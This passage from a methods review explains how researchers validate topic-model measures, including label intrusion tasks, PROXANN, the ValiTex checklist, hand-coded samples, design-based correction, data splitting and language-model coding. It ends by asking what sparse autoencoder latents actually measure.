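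Ying and colleagues recommend the new task partly because it ranked the five models in the same order as held-out likelihood did. This is a weak reason, because Chang and colleagues found that models with better held-out likelihood could have less coherent topics. A better reason is that the new task distinguished the unfinished model from the others more clearly than the older tasks did.

The new task covers more of a topic than the original word intrusion task, but no more than 20 words. If only a few words in a topic have substantial probability, the last of the 20 may be practically random. The coders also never see a label.

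### Testing the labels

Ying and colleagues therefore designed two more tasks, in which coders see a post and some of the researcher's labels. They used ten topics about domestic policy and ten about military and foreign affairs, all from the 100-topic model. Each topic had a careful label, based on its words and 50 posts, and a cursory label, based on its words alone. Coders read only posts about domestic policy.

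In the label intrusion task, a coder reads a post and sees four labels. Three belong to the domestic topics with the highest proportions in the post, and the coder tries to pick out the one that doesn't. In the optimal label task, only one of the four labels belongs to the post's most prominent topic, and the coder picks the label that best summarises the post. In both tasks, a coder guessing at random would be right one time in four.

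| Task | Where the wrong labels come from | Careful labels | Cursory labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the intruding label | Domestic policy | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Find the intruding label | Military and foreign affairs | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Pick the best label | Domestic policy (all three) | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| Pick the best label | Military and foreign affairs (all three) | 96.4% | 91.8% |

When all the labels were about domestic policy, coders did better with the careful labels than with the cursory ones, as Ying and colleagues had expected. When the intruding label came from military and foreign affairs, coders did equally well with both sets, because any domestic policy label will seem to fit a post on student loans if the alternative is "Terrorism". A researcher who reported only the 93.9% from this second test would make a poor set of labels look excellent.

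The alternatives should therefore match the researcher's claim. The 96.4% score is reassuring if the claim is that senators write more about domestic policy than about foreign affairs, but for a claim that they write more about health care than about drug abuse, the relevant scores are 70.3% and 78.8%.

Some of the correct answers are also lucky guesses. If coders either know the answer or choose at random among the four labels, a score of 70.3% means that they knew the answer (0.703 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 60% of the time, and a score of 49.0% means that they knew it only 32% of the time. These topics were relatively easy, and Ying and colleagues say that even 70% might be concerning, depending on what the researcher does next.

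A label can also score well when it describes only part of a topic. Suppose a researcher had given the label "Healthcare" to the topic that combines health care with reproductive rights. Coders would probably choose "Healthcare" over "Agriculture", "Wall Street" and "Higher Education" both for a post about insurance and for a post about abortion law. They might reveal the problem if "Reproductive Rights" were one of the alternatives, but the alternatives are always the labels of the model's other topics.

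Ying and colleagues also had coders choose the best label from a list of candidates. They warn against relying on this method, because coders who read individual posts may favour a specific label even when the topic is much broader.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show that these tasks always identify the better labels, because there are no true labels to compare them with. They also decline to set a passing score. A score of 61.6% might be good for a technical collection and bad for an easy one, and they worry that a fixed threshold for publication would cause the same trouble as the threshold for p-values. At a minimum, they expect scores well above guessing, and they suggest that researchers evaluate several models to put the scores in context.

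Most statistical uses of topics, including averages and regressions, treat topic proportions as an interval scale, on which a difference of 0.1 means the same amount everywhere. None of the tasks tests this assumption. Suppose that a post's proportion for a health care topic is 0.90 if the post is entirely about health care, 0.20 if half of it is, and 0.05 if none of it is. One senator writes only posts that are half about health care, and averages 0.20. Another writes equal numbers of posts entirely about health care and posts about other subjects, and averages (0.90 + 0.05) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.48. Both senators give half of their writing to health care, but the second senator's average is more than twice the first's. This could happen even if coders found the best label for every post.

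### Applying a reader's category to new documents

The label tasks require labels that a researcher has already written. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, have readers write their own, and then test whether the model's proportions follow them. Their procedure imitates the way people develop categories when they code texts by hand:

1. A reader sees a topic's 15 most probable words and seven of its documents, and writes a label for the category they seem to share.
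2. The reader sees seven new documents, spread evenly over the model's ranking for the topic, and rates from 1 to 5 how well each fits the category. At least one of them has a proportion near zero.
3. The reader ranks the seven new documents by how well they represent the category.

If the topic is a good measure of the category, documents with higher proportions should get higher ratings. Hoyle and colleagues check this with a correlation called Kendall's τ. When there are no ties,

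τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Seven documents make 21 pairs. If the reader and the model put 18 pairs in the same order and 3 in the opposite order, τ = (18 − 3) ÷ 21 ≈ 0.71. Perfect agreement gives 1, and an unrelated order gives about 0.

Hoyle and colleagues tested eight topics from each of three models on Wikipedia articles, and another eight from each on summaries of bills in Congress. They recruited at least four readers for each topic. LDA's scores matched the readers' judgments best, followed by those of CTM, a neural model, and then BERTopic. For several BERTopic topics on Wikipedia, τ was negative, so documents with higher scores tended to fit the readers' categories worse.

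The pattern of disagreement can help locate a problem. When readers disagreed with each other, the topic was usually too broad or had several themes. When they agreed with each other but not with the model, the model had more likely assigned documents badly. For example, LDA sometimes assigned a document entirely to one topic because no other topic suited it better, which nobody could have found out from the topic's top words.

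This procedure comes closer to testing validity than the intrusion tasks do, because it checks proportions across the ranking. But the reader's category may not match the researcher's concept. For example, one topic from the bills included the words "act", "consumer", "credit", "employee" and "card". One reader labelled it "Individual Protection Laws" and another "Labor Laws and Protections". A bill about credit card fees could fit the first label but hardly the second. A researcher with a particular concept in mind could skip the first step and give readers a written definition instead. Hoyle and colleagues say their approach can also use labels from experts.

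Kendall's τ also depends only on the order of the documents. If the model halved all of a topic's proportions, τ would stay the same, so a high value doesn't show that the proportions form an interval scale.

Because human readers are expensive, Hoyle and colleagues had language models follow the same steps. For single documents, the better models' ratings matched those of the human readers about as well as another human's did. The models were less successful at identifying the best topics. When topics were ranked by the ratings, the highest correlation between a model's ranking and the human ranking was 0.48 for Wikipedia and 0.34 for the bills.

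These correlations are low, but a single human reader's ranking correlated with that of the other readers at only 0.41 and 0.09. NPMI barely correlated with the human ranking, at −0.15 and 0.01. The language models came out in 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better. But even a much better model would replace only one reader, so it couldn't show disagreement among several readers, which is one of the clearest signs of a bad topic.

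### The ValiTex checklist

With so many checks available, a researcher could run several and report only the ones that a topic passes. A standard list makes this harder. Birkenmaier and colleagues provide one in their ValiTex framework, which asks for three kinds of evidence:

- Substantive evidence consists of a definition of the concept, an explanation of how it should appear in texts, and reasons for the choice of data, method and preprocessing.
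- Structural evidence comes from examining the model and its output, for instance by reading the documents with the highest scores.
- External evidence comes from comparing the scores with independent information, such as hand-coded documents or how people voted.

Researchers should also repeat the analysis with different preprocessing, settings and numbers of topics to see whether the result changes. The checklist marks each step as recommended or optional for a given type of method. Birkenmaier and colleagues ask researchers to explain why they left out any recommended step.

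Some of these ratings are questionable for topic models. Birkenmaier and colleagues recommend automated coherence scores, even though these often disagree with human judgment. They treat word intrusion as optional, along with tests of whether scores predict outside events or behaviour. Grimmer's earmark vote check would therefore be optional, whereas Ying and colleagues consider such checks the best available. Birkenmaier and colleagues based their ratings on a review of published studies, interviews with researchers and conference discussions, and did not test which steps catch bad measures.

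They recommend comparing scores with hand-coded documents, for topic models and every other method on the list. They also warn that external evidence isn't enough, since a badly biased model's scores can still correlate with the variables they should.

Before fitting any model, two or more people can code a small sample of documents by hand. This step is rated optional, but it is probably more useful than that rating suggests. If the coders can't agree on which posts are about health care, the definition needs more work, and a topic model is unlikely to identify those posts reliably either.

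### Hand-coded samples

The most direct test compares topic proportions with careful hand coding of a random sample of documents. The coding uses the researcher's own definition of the concept, and the sample includes documents with low topic proportions.

Suppose people code 1,000 random posts and find that 200 are about health care. Selecting posts where the topic's proportion is above one half gives 150 posts, of which 135 are about health care. The topic's precision, the share of selected posts that are relevant, is 135 ÷ 150 = 90%. Its recall, the share of relevant posts that are selected, is 135 ÷ 200 = 67.5%. A researcher who read only posts with high proportions could estimate the precision well, but would never see the 65 relevant posts below the cutoff.

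These errors matter more when they affect some groups' posts more than others'. A topic that misses a third of every senator's posts about health care may still give roughly correct comparisons between senators, but one that mostly misses posts by women could create a false difference between women and men or hide a real one.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) showed that such errors can seriously bias results even when a program labels 80% to 90% of documents correctly. For example, a program might label 1,000 posts by women and 1,000 by men, with 100 posts in each group about health care. If it finds all 200 of these but also wrongly marks another 100 of the women's posts, it labels 95% of the posts correctly but counts twice as many health care posts by women as by men.

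Their remedy is called design-based supervised learning. The researcher chooses some documents at random for hand coding, with known probabilities, and uses them to correct the scores of the whole collection. For each document i,

corrected scoreᵢ = predicted scoreᵢ + (Rᵢ ÷ πᵢ) × (hand codeᵢ − predicted scoreᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is 1 if people coded the document and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the researcher chooses it for hand coding. If people code one document in 20, each error they find counts 20 times, once for that document and 19 times for documents that nobody coded. Averaged over all possible samples, these corrections cancel the bias in the predicted scores, however large it is. This works because the researcher controls the sampling, and it requires no assumption about why the predictions are wrong.

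The correction would help with the merged topic that made up 30% of both women's and men's posts, when women gave 10% of their posts to reproductive rights and men gave 2%. If the researcher used this topic's proportions as the predicted scores for attention to reproductive rights, the hand codes would average 20 percentage points lower than the proportions for women and 28 points lower for men, apart from sampling error. The corrected averages would then be 30 − 20 = 10% for women and 30 − 28 = 2% for men.

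Nearly all of the information in this example comes from the hand codes, but a better predictor would make the estimate more precise. With 500 hand-coded posts, of which 10% are relevant, the hand codes have a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.30, so the standard error of their simple average is 0.30 ÷ √500 ≈ 1.3 percentage points. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the whole collection is very large, the standard error falls to about 0.15 ÷ √500 ≈ 0.7 points. The researcher would need to code about 2,000 posts to get the same precision from hand codes alone. In the full method, a model trained on hand-coded documents makes the predictions, and topic proportions can be among its inputs.

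Design-based supervised learning corrects averages and regression results, but it doesn't make a bad topic any better at measuring individual posts. It also relies entirely on the hand codes, so any consistent mistake by the coders remains in the corrected estimate.

### Switching to a supervised classifier

A researcher who has defined a concept and coded several hundred posts may no longer need a topic model. They could train a supervised classifier on those posts to recognise the concept in others, or give the definition to a language model. Grimmer decided against supervised methods in 2010 because he was still uncertain which topics senators might raise, but this reason no longer applies once a researcher has settled on a concept. Training also fits a classifier to the researcher's definition, which is not used to fit a topic model.

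Ying and colleagues mention a study in which Pan and Chen explored their documents with a topic model, then used supervised learning to make the measurements behind their conclusions. Grimmer and Stewart also see the two methods as complementary.

Birkenmaier and colleagues use a study of sexism on social media by Samory and colleagues as an example. Samory and colleagues began with the concept, dividing sexism into four parts based on earlier research, and wrote a detailed codebook for people to follow. They also changed a few words in sexist messages to make them no longer sexist. Some of the classifiers trained on these altered messages learned to rely on more general features. A topic model would have trouble telling the two versions apart because they share nearly all their words.

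A classifier can also be invalid, because it may learn something that merely accompanies the concept in the coded sample, such as the way Democrats write about health care. The researcher therefore has to test it on hand-coded documents left out of the training data. Birkenmaier and colleagues avoid commercial language models for measurement, since a company can change them without notice and make a result impossible to reproduce. Researchers can prevent this by using a model they can download and keep.

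A classifier for health care finds only what its definition covers, so it won't reveal that senators have started to write about a related subject nobody had thought of. Researchers can keep using the topic model to look for such subjects. If they are unsure whether to use the topic model's proportions or the classifier for measurement, they can compare both with the same hand-coded sample.

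## What published studies report, and whether exploration needs validation

A hand-coded sample is the most direct test of a topic, but articles in political science journals seldom report one. Ying and colleagues reviewed 20 articles from the *American Political Science Review*, the *American Journal of Political Science* and the *Journal of Politics*, and recorded what evidence each gave about the meaning of its topics. Two of the review's three authors coded each article independently, and all three discussed the disagreements.

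Nineteen of the twenty articles showed word lists or word clouds for at least some topics, and eleven of those gave no other evidence. Four articles reported a statistic such as held-out likelihood or an automated coherence score, and five described a check designed for the study. Only one article had all three kinds of evidence. The twentieth article printed none of them, although its replication files contained a word list.

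Even the five study-specific checks differ widely. Blumenau and Lauderdale coded 200 documents by hand for whether they concerned the euro crisis. Motolinia fitted 450 topics and compared two of them with outside events. Barberá and colleagues compared one of their 46 topics with outside events, but they also built a website where anyone can look through the words and sample documents. Parthasarathy and colleagues ran the check that Ying and colleagues consider the most thorough, comparing topics from public deliberations in India with theoretical predictions and with survey responses from people who had observed them.

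Word lists alone leave readers with the doubts described in earlier sections. In one of the articles, a topic about the European debt crisis has top stems that fit it well, such as "eurozone", "bank" and "greec". But the list also includes "auster" and "deficit", which seem to fit two of the article's other labels better, one about austerity and one about public finances. A reader can't tell from the list how much of the writing about austerity ended up in the debt crisis topic.

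Ying and colleagues counted only checks that the articles reported. Although they think careful reading may be the most important check, they excluded researchers' statements that they had read the documents, because readers can't verify them. Some articles may also have needed less checking. Pan and Chen, for example, explored with a topic model and then measured with supervised learning. They don't count as having a study-specific check because they didn't test what the topics meant, but their conclusions depended much less on the topics than those of a study that put topic proportions straight into a regression. So the review shows that readers usually get little evidence that the measures are valid, but it doesn't show how many of the measures were bad.

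### A review of 789 studies

Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues (2025) took a much larger sample. They searched four databases for studies with "topic model" or a similar term in the title, abstract or keywords and a word beginning with "valid" anywhere in the text. This produced 1,556 results, of which 789 met their criteria. These studies appeared between January 2004 and March 2022, more than half of them in conference proceedings. Many of the most common outlets are in computer science.

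The reviewers recorded everything that the researchers themselves presented as validation and found 445 methods. Merging duplicates and close relatives left 138, and dropping the rarest left 32, which the reviewers sorted into eight categories. The table separates studies of social questions from studies aimed at improving the method, though a study could do both.

| What the researchers did | Questions about society | Work on the method | All studies |
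|---|---|---|---|
| Compared several models | 37.1% | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Inspected the model's own output | 76.7% | 38.3% | 54.2% |
| Calculated error rates against known answers | 22.7% | 60.2% | 44.5% |
| Used the topics in a later task | 49.3% | 36.3% | 40.6% |
| Calculated information-theoretic measures of fit | 19.1% | 28.6% | 24.2% |
| Compared the topics with outside information | 32.4% | 15.2% | 22.4% |
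| Scored the top words | 22.4% | 22.1% | 22.3% |
| Measured distances between topics or documents | 7.8% | 9.5% | 8.4% |

In studies with questions about society, researchers most often validated the model by inspecting its output and judging whether it made sense. Fewer than a quarter of these studies compared the model with known answers, often hand-coded documents. The share of all studies that used error rates fell from about 60% in 2011 to about a third in 2022, while the share that inspected the output rose from under 40% to almost 70%. The share that compared the model with outside information rose from 10% to nearly 25%.

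The figure for later tasks is harder to interpret because it includes studies that treated a regression with topics as evidence that the topics were valid. Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues point out that this only postpones the problem, because someone still has to evaluate the regression. A researcher who uses a regression this way also cannot report it as a finding.

The average study used about four methods from three categories, but researchers didn't settle on the same ones. To test for this, Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues looked at which pairs of categories appeared together in a study and calculated the entropy of the pairs in each year:

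H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of each pair. Eight categories make 28 possible pairs. If every study used the same pair, H would be 0, and if all 28 were equally common, it would be log₂ 28, or about 4.8. A falling H would mean researchers were converging on a few pairs. H stayed roughly level for a decade. It also didn't fall among the core social sciences or when highly cited studies were given more weight.

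The sample includes only studies that use a word like "valid" or "validation", so these percentages don't describe topic modelling as a whole. Suppose researchers published 1,000 studies with topic models, 600 of them used such a word, and 54.2% of those 600, or about 325, inspected the output. The share among all 1,000 could then be as low as 32.5%, if none of the other 400 inspected the output, or as high as 72.5%, if all of them did so without calling it validation. Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues acknowledge that their review can't show how many studies skip validation. The review also can't detect checks that researchers carried out but didn't describe.

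### Whether there should be a standard

Many methodologists see this as a gap that the field should close. In *Three Gaps in Computational Text Analysis Methods for Social Sciences*, Baden, Pipal and colleagues (2022) argue that developers have put technology ahead of validity and given too little attention to how researchers turn social science concepts into measurements. They add that the tools extract specific contents or patterns, while researchers often need to measure several complex things in the same text. Their third gap is the dominance of tools for English. Other critics complain that researchers have no agreed way to validate topic models or report what they did. The label tasks of Ying and colleagues and the checklist of Birkenmaier and colleagues are attempts to address some of these problems.

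Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues doubt that a single validation standard could work for topic models. They argue that conventional statistical tests measure how closely a model approximates the one real process assumed to have generated the data, and that topic models have no such target. One model may be best for summarising documents and another for following themes over time, and neither is the true description of the collection. They therefore think researchers should choose the validation that suits their purpose and explain the choice. They recommend borrowing from qualitative research, for instance by describing in detail how an interpretation came about and by consulting people with experience of the subject. They don't object to shared methods as such, and they call neglecting validation altogether the most fatal error.

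Their premise is right, but it supports less than they conclude. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) start from almost the same premise in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*. They call any rule that turns texts into categories or numbers a "codebook function", whether a person or a program applies it, and they say that no single codebook is correct, since the appropriate one depends on the theory. But they argue that once a researcher has settled on a question, the codebook can be evaluated for that question. They compare this with gross domestic product. There is no one correct measure of the size of an economy, but readers can still ask how well GDP captures what an economist is writing about.

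A standard could account for this by varying with the claim. For example, a journal could require anyone who reports differences in topic proportions between groups to publish a definition of the concept and compare the proportions with a hand-coded random sample from each group. This rule would apply to studies of health care in the Senate and of immigration in newspapers, although the definitions and coders would differ. It wouldn't apply to someone who used a topic model to organise an archive.

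The lack of convergence doesn't settle the matter. Researchers may use different methods because they have different purposes, as Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues suggest, or because nobody requires a particular method and some take much less work than others. The entropy would stay constant in either case.

### When exploration becomes measurement

Researchers sometimes respond to demands for validation by saying that they use topic models only to explore. Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues have some sympathy for this. They think topic modelling may not be ideal for measurement, and suggest using its results to form hypotheses and then testing them with another method.

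The defence is sound when the conclusion doesn't depend on the topic's numbers. Suppose a historian fits a topic model to a hospital's archive, notices a topic with the words "soup", "cold" and "tray", and finds letters of complaint about the food. The historian can quote those letters as evidence of the complaints even if half of the topic turns out to be about the weather.

If the historian writes that complaints about food doubled after 1950, the claim depends on the topic's proportions in letters the historian may never have read. The claim is a measurement even without a regression or hypothesis test, and it could be wrong if worse weather, rather than more complaints about food, raised those proportions. Claiming that a subject is absent is also risky, because a topic model may have no topic for a subject that is plainly in the texts. For example, nobody who labelled the topics from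 the sustainability reports found one about diversity.

A regression makes the change from exploring to measuring easier to see. *Decoding Funded Research* (2025) fits topic models to funded research and then regresses each topic's proportion on gender and province. Each coefficient is the difference between one group's average topic proportion and the overall average, so a coefficient of 0.03 for women would mean that their average was three percentage points above the overall one. That is a finding about what women study only if the topic's label is right for both women's and men's research. For one of its models, the study also draws repeatedly from the model's estimated distribution of topic proportions, so that the margins of error reflect some of the uncertainty in those proportions. These draws all come from the same fitted model, so they can't show that its label is wrong.

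It is often hard to tell whether an article used topics for exploration or measurement. Ying and colleagues considered leaving out articles that didn't use topics for measurement, but found this too difficult to judge reliably. They observe that quantitative articles tend to present everything as a hypothesis test, including patterns the researchers discovered in the data.

A regression that uses a topic proportion as a predictor can have a further problem even if every label is right. Jiang (2026), in *Moment-Based Inference for Regression with Latent Dirichlet Covariates*, points out that a document of fixed length contains only limited information about its own topic proportions. Collecting more documents improves the estimates of the topics but doesn't remove this limit, because each document stays the same length.

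A simple case shows what this can do. Suppose that documents have two topics with no words in common, that the first topic's true proportion is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that a researcher estimates it as the share of a document's ten words that belong to this topic. The true proportions have a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The errors from having only ten words have an average variance of (1/6) ÷ 10, or about 0.017. A regression on the estimated proportions then shrinks the coefficient by the factor

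0.083 ÷ (0.083 + 0.017) ≈ 0.83

so a true effect of 6 appears as about 5, however many documents there are. With documents of 200 words the factor would be above 0.99. The errors in single posts mostly cancelled out in a senator's average, but here they don't cancel, because each document enters the regression with its own error.

In Jiang's simulations, confidence intervals from ordinary regressions on estimated topic proportions contained the true value much less often than they should have, even when the estimation used the topics' exact word probabilities. Jiang's alternative method estimates the regression coefficient from patterns in the words and the outcome, without estimating any document's proportions, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should have. The method assumes that LDA describes the documents correctly, and the researcher still has to label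 the topics.

### Splitting the data

Discovering a category in a collection and then testing a hypothesis about it in the same collection uses the data twice. In the published version of their paper on codebook functions, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) explain why this is a problem for experiments in which people respond in writing.

They imagine an experiment with four people, two of whom receive a treatment. Persons 1 and 2 would write about candidates' morals if treated and about taxes if not. Persons 3 and 4 would write about polarisation if treated and about immigration if not. If persons 1 and 2 are randomly chosen for treatment, everybody writes about morals or immigration, and the researcher finds two categories. If persons 1 and 3 are chosen, the researcher finds four. Of the six ways to choose two people, two produce two categories and the other four produce four categories.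 In some of these cases there is no tax category, so the effect on how much people write about taxes is undefined. Statisticians judge an estimate by how it would vary if the treatment were assigned again, but they can't do that here because each assignment may produce different effects to estimate.

The other danger is overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns for real ones. Suppose the treatment has no effect on any of 20 topics, and a researcher tests each at the usual 5% level. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher can also refit the model or redraw the categories until an effect appears. Egami and colleagues note that people are very good at justifying a category after the fact, so they don't think validation alone is enough protection.

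Their remedy is to divide the documents at random, usually in half:

1. Set one half aside before doing anything else, including preprocessing.
2. Use the other half to fit models, read documents and choose the categories.
3. Validate the categories there, and fix the labels and the plan for the analysis.
4. Apply the finished codebook to the half set aside, once, and estimate the effects.
5. Check that the labels also fit the documents in that half, without changing anything.

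If the researcher picks the one promising topic out of 20 using half the documents and tests only that topic on the other half, the probability of a false positive goes back to 5%. But standard errors are about √2 ≈ 1.4 times as large, because the test uses only half the documents. Schwitter, Bach and Klamm (2026) recommend the same procedure to sociologists in *Text as Data and Causal Inference in Sociology*.

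Egami and colleagues asked people whether a man who had entered the United States illegally should go to prison, and why. Some respondents read that he had already served time for a violent crime and been deported, and others read that he had never been in prison. The researchers fitted a topic model to half of the answers and grouped the topics under three headings they had chosen in advance: prison, deportation and permission to stay. When they applied the model to the other half, some of the labels turned out to be inaccurate. Relabelling the topics then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they repeated the experiment with 1,094 new respondents. Two of the researchers labelled the new topics separately and compared results before looking at the second half. The easily confused labels "No prison, deportation" and "Crime, small amount of jail time, then deportation" come from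 this final round. People who read about the violent crime wrote more about deportation and maximum punishment.

The researchers in this study found the labeling mistake by rechecking the labels. Splitting the data did not correct the mistake, but it did prevent them from fixing it without disclosing it. Splitting protects against patterns that arise by chance, but a topic that merges health insurance with reproductive rights will usually do so in both halves of a collection. A difference between women and men that results from the merger will then also appear in both halves.

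It also isn't always possible to repeat a study with new data. For example, researchers can't collect a new set of press releases from the senators of 2007. They can still hold back part of an archive for testing, but if a senator's office reuses the same paragraphs in many releases, a random split will put copies in both parts. Holding back all the releases from some senators would be a stricter test.

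Measuring the concept again with a different method tests a topic's label more directly, provided the second method starts from a definition of the concept. *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) suggests a weaker version for short survey answers, in which researchers discover topics with BERTopic and use them to inform a structural topic model for inference. This may give better topics, but the second model is also a topic model, so its proportions need the same validation as those from any other topic model.

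### Language models as measuring instruments

Many researchers now measure a concept by asking a language model to code texts. The two reviews of topic models end too early to cover this practice. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in eight leading journals of political science, sociology, psychology and general social science. They found 27 papers in which researchers prompted a language model to produce a number or category for a social concept. None were in the sociology journals. The 27 papers included 50 such measurement tasks. The model coded data in 47 of them and stood in for survey respondents in the other three.

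Researchers can hardly use the exploration defence here, since they have to name a concept to write the prompt. But in 29 of the 50 tasks, they gave only a word or short phrase and didn't define it. One prompt instructed the model to label a post 1 or 0 for offensiveness, without explaining what "offensive" meant. Only four tasks had a prompt that specified what to include and what to leave out. Desai and colleagues worry that researchers who don't define a concept leave its definition to the model. People who code texts together can at least discuss what they take a word to mean, but nobody can tell which meaning a model has applied.

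A longer prompt may not solve this, because earlier work found that detailed definitions sometimes make a model's coding worse. Desai and colleagues therefore think a precise definition is mainly useful for validation, where researchers can check the results against it.

The papers reported some validation for 42 of the 50 tasks. In 39 tasks, the researchers compared the model's answers with another measure of the same concept, and in 30 of those the other measure was human coding or survey data. Such comparisons with people were more common than the reviews of topic models would suggest, perhaps because a model that codes texts is an obvious replacement for a human coder, but the samples are too different for a strict comparison. For 28 of the 42 tasks, the researchers considered only one kind of validity. Five of the eight tasks without any validation supplied data for a paper's main analysis.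 One paper had a model code headlines for four concepts and validated only the most important one.

Some of the comparisons are also weaker than they sound. In eight tasks, the researchers compared the language model with an off-the-shelf program such as LIWC, which counts words from fixed lists, and in six of these they hadn't checked that the program worked for their purpose. Other comparisons used very small samples, in one case 50 posts out of 68,000. If 2% of the posts belong to a category, a random sample of 50 will contain one of them on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none.

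Researchers may also lose data without reporting which texts they lost. In one study, researchers discarded texts that triggered a content filter, and in another, they asked the model repeatedly until it gave a number. If a filter removes posts about sexual violence more often than posts about taxes, the remaining posts will understate how much people write about sexual violence, even if the model codes every remaining post correctly.

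Most of these papers used outdated models, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes when the task is clear. But a better model doesn't help if the researcher never defined the concept, because then no one can tell which of the model's answers are mistakes.

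## What a sparse autoencoder latent could be a measure of

When social scientists ask a language model to code posts for offensiveness, they at least know that the result is supposed to be about the posts. With a sparse autoencoder latent, even that can be unclear. Suppose a researcher finds a latent that is active on passages in Arabic and labels it "Arabic text". The researcher could be making a claim about the text, about what the language model represents, or about what it uses:

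| Target | What the label claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The text | The latent is active on Arabic passages and inactive on others | Activation values for a random sample of passages whose language people have identified |
| What the model represents | The model's activations distinguish Arabic from everything else along this latent's direction | Activation values that change when the language changes and stay the same when only other things change |
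| What the model uses | The model relies on this direction, for example to reply in Arabic | A change in the output, of the predicted kind, when the researcher alters this latent's activation value and nothing else |

If the claim is about text, the latent is a measure in the same sense as a topic, and researchers can test it in the same way, against hand-coded samples. It doesn't matter why the latent is active. If a collection contains only Arabic and English, a latent that responds to the Arabic script will still measure the language perfectly.

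The same latent would not be evidence that the model represents the Arabic language. Persian uses a version of the same script, so the latent would also be active on Persian, and the right label would be "Arabic script". Similarly, the latent labelled "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress" may respond to inaction in general. A researcher could test this with complaints about an idle school board.

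A latent that is inaccurate as a measure of the text can still be an accurate measure of the model's internal state. Peng and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the word had appeared. This is a false positive if the latent is used to measure the text, but it seems to correctly measure what the model was preparing to write, which Lindsey and colleagues confirmed by intervening on the model.

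### What it takes to represent something

People disagree about what it means for a system to represent something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels. At the least restrictive level, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. The next level requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. The most restrictive level requires the system to use the information.

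A language model's activations easily meet the requirement of carrying information about a text, because the model computes them from that text. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a deterministic model's activations can't contain information that was absent from the input, so the interesting question is how the model organises the information it was given. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues that a score for reading a property from activations means little until researchers compare it with a floor. For example, if a classifier identifies angry reviews from a model's activations with 85% accuracy, but another gets 84% from simple word counts, the first result is weak evidence that the model represents anger.

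The format of the information matters more. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the information needed to identify an object, but the brain has to process them heavily before a simple readout, such as a weighted sum, can identify it. An ordinary sparse autoencoder computes each activation value from a single weighted sum, with negative results set to zero. So if a latent tracks Arabic accurately, the information is available in a simple format. But the researcher trained the encoder that extracts this information, and the language model itself may have no component that extracts it.

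It can also be hard to say what a state represents. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Baker and colleagues note that, going by correlation alone, such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture. More examples of the same kind wouldn't settle the question. A researcher would need cases where some of these are present without the others, just as Persian text uses the Arabic script but not the Arabic language.

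### Information that plays no part in behaviour

A model can represent something in a convenient format and still not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between all the information that a researcher can decode from a system and the part that later computation uses. The distinction comes from neuroscience, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object.

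Hu and colleagues report similar findings for language models. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. Elazar and colleagues removed information about a property from a model's activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They found that a classifier's accuracy in decoding the property did not reliably indicate how much the model depended on it.

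*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing, which could explain why some of the information in them is unused. For example, a model might detect early on that a word is plural, use this to choose a verb, and still carry the information through later layers that don't use it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied models that count the objects in an image, and found that how easily the count can be decoded from a layer doesn't show whether that layer's vectors affect the answer. These models compute a vector for each patch of the image. In the final layer, the count is easy to decode from the vectors for patches with objects, but replacing those vectors doesn't change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them does change the answer, although the count is hard to decode there.

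*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap with latents. Only about 12% of the latents most aligned with a truth-detecting classifier were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answers were most sensitive.

A claim that a model uses a latent also has to specify how the model uses it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent that is active on the word "primary". When they raised its activation to a high value, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it were continuing a text whose last word was "primary". This supports the claim that later layers use the latent as a record of the last word read, and counts against the claim that the latent makes the model write "primary".

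### Deriving the autoencoder's loss from a topic model

Girrbach and Akata approach the question through the mathematics of sparse autoencoders. They start from an invented account of how embeddings come about, much as LDA starts from an invented account of documents. An embedding is a vector that a model computes for a whole document or image. In their continuous topic model, each embedding D arises like this:

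1. Draw the document's topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA.
2. Draw the number of contributions from a Poisson distribution with mean ρ. Contributions take the place of words.
3. For each contribution, pick a topic with the topic proportions as the odds. Draw a direction close to that topic's average direction μₖ, and draw a positive strength from a gamma distribution. The contribution is the strength times the direction.
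4. Add up the contributions, plus some normally distributed noise with variance σ².

Here, the embedding is the sum of small vectors, one added by each pick, whereas in LDA each pick adds a word to the document.

Girrbach and Akata need three assumptions to get from this account to the autoencoder's loss:

- There are very many contributions and each is very weak. The mean number ρ grows without limit while the shape parameter of the gamma distribution shrinks, so that their product approaches a fixed number κ.
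- Directions don't vary within a topic, so every contribution from topic k points exactly along μₖ.
- Given the topic proportions, the total strengths of the different topics are independent of each other.

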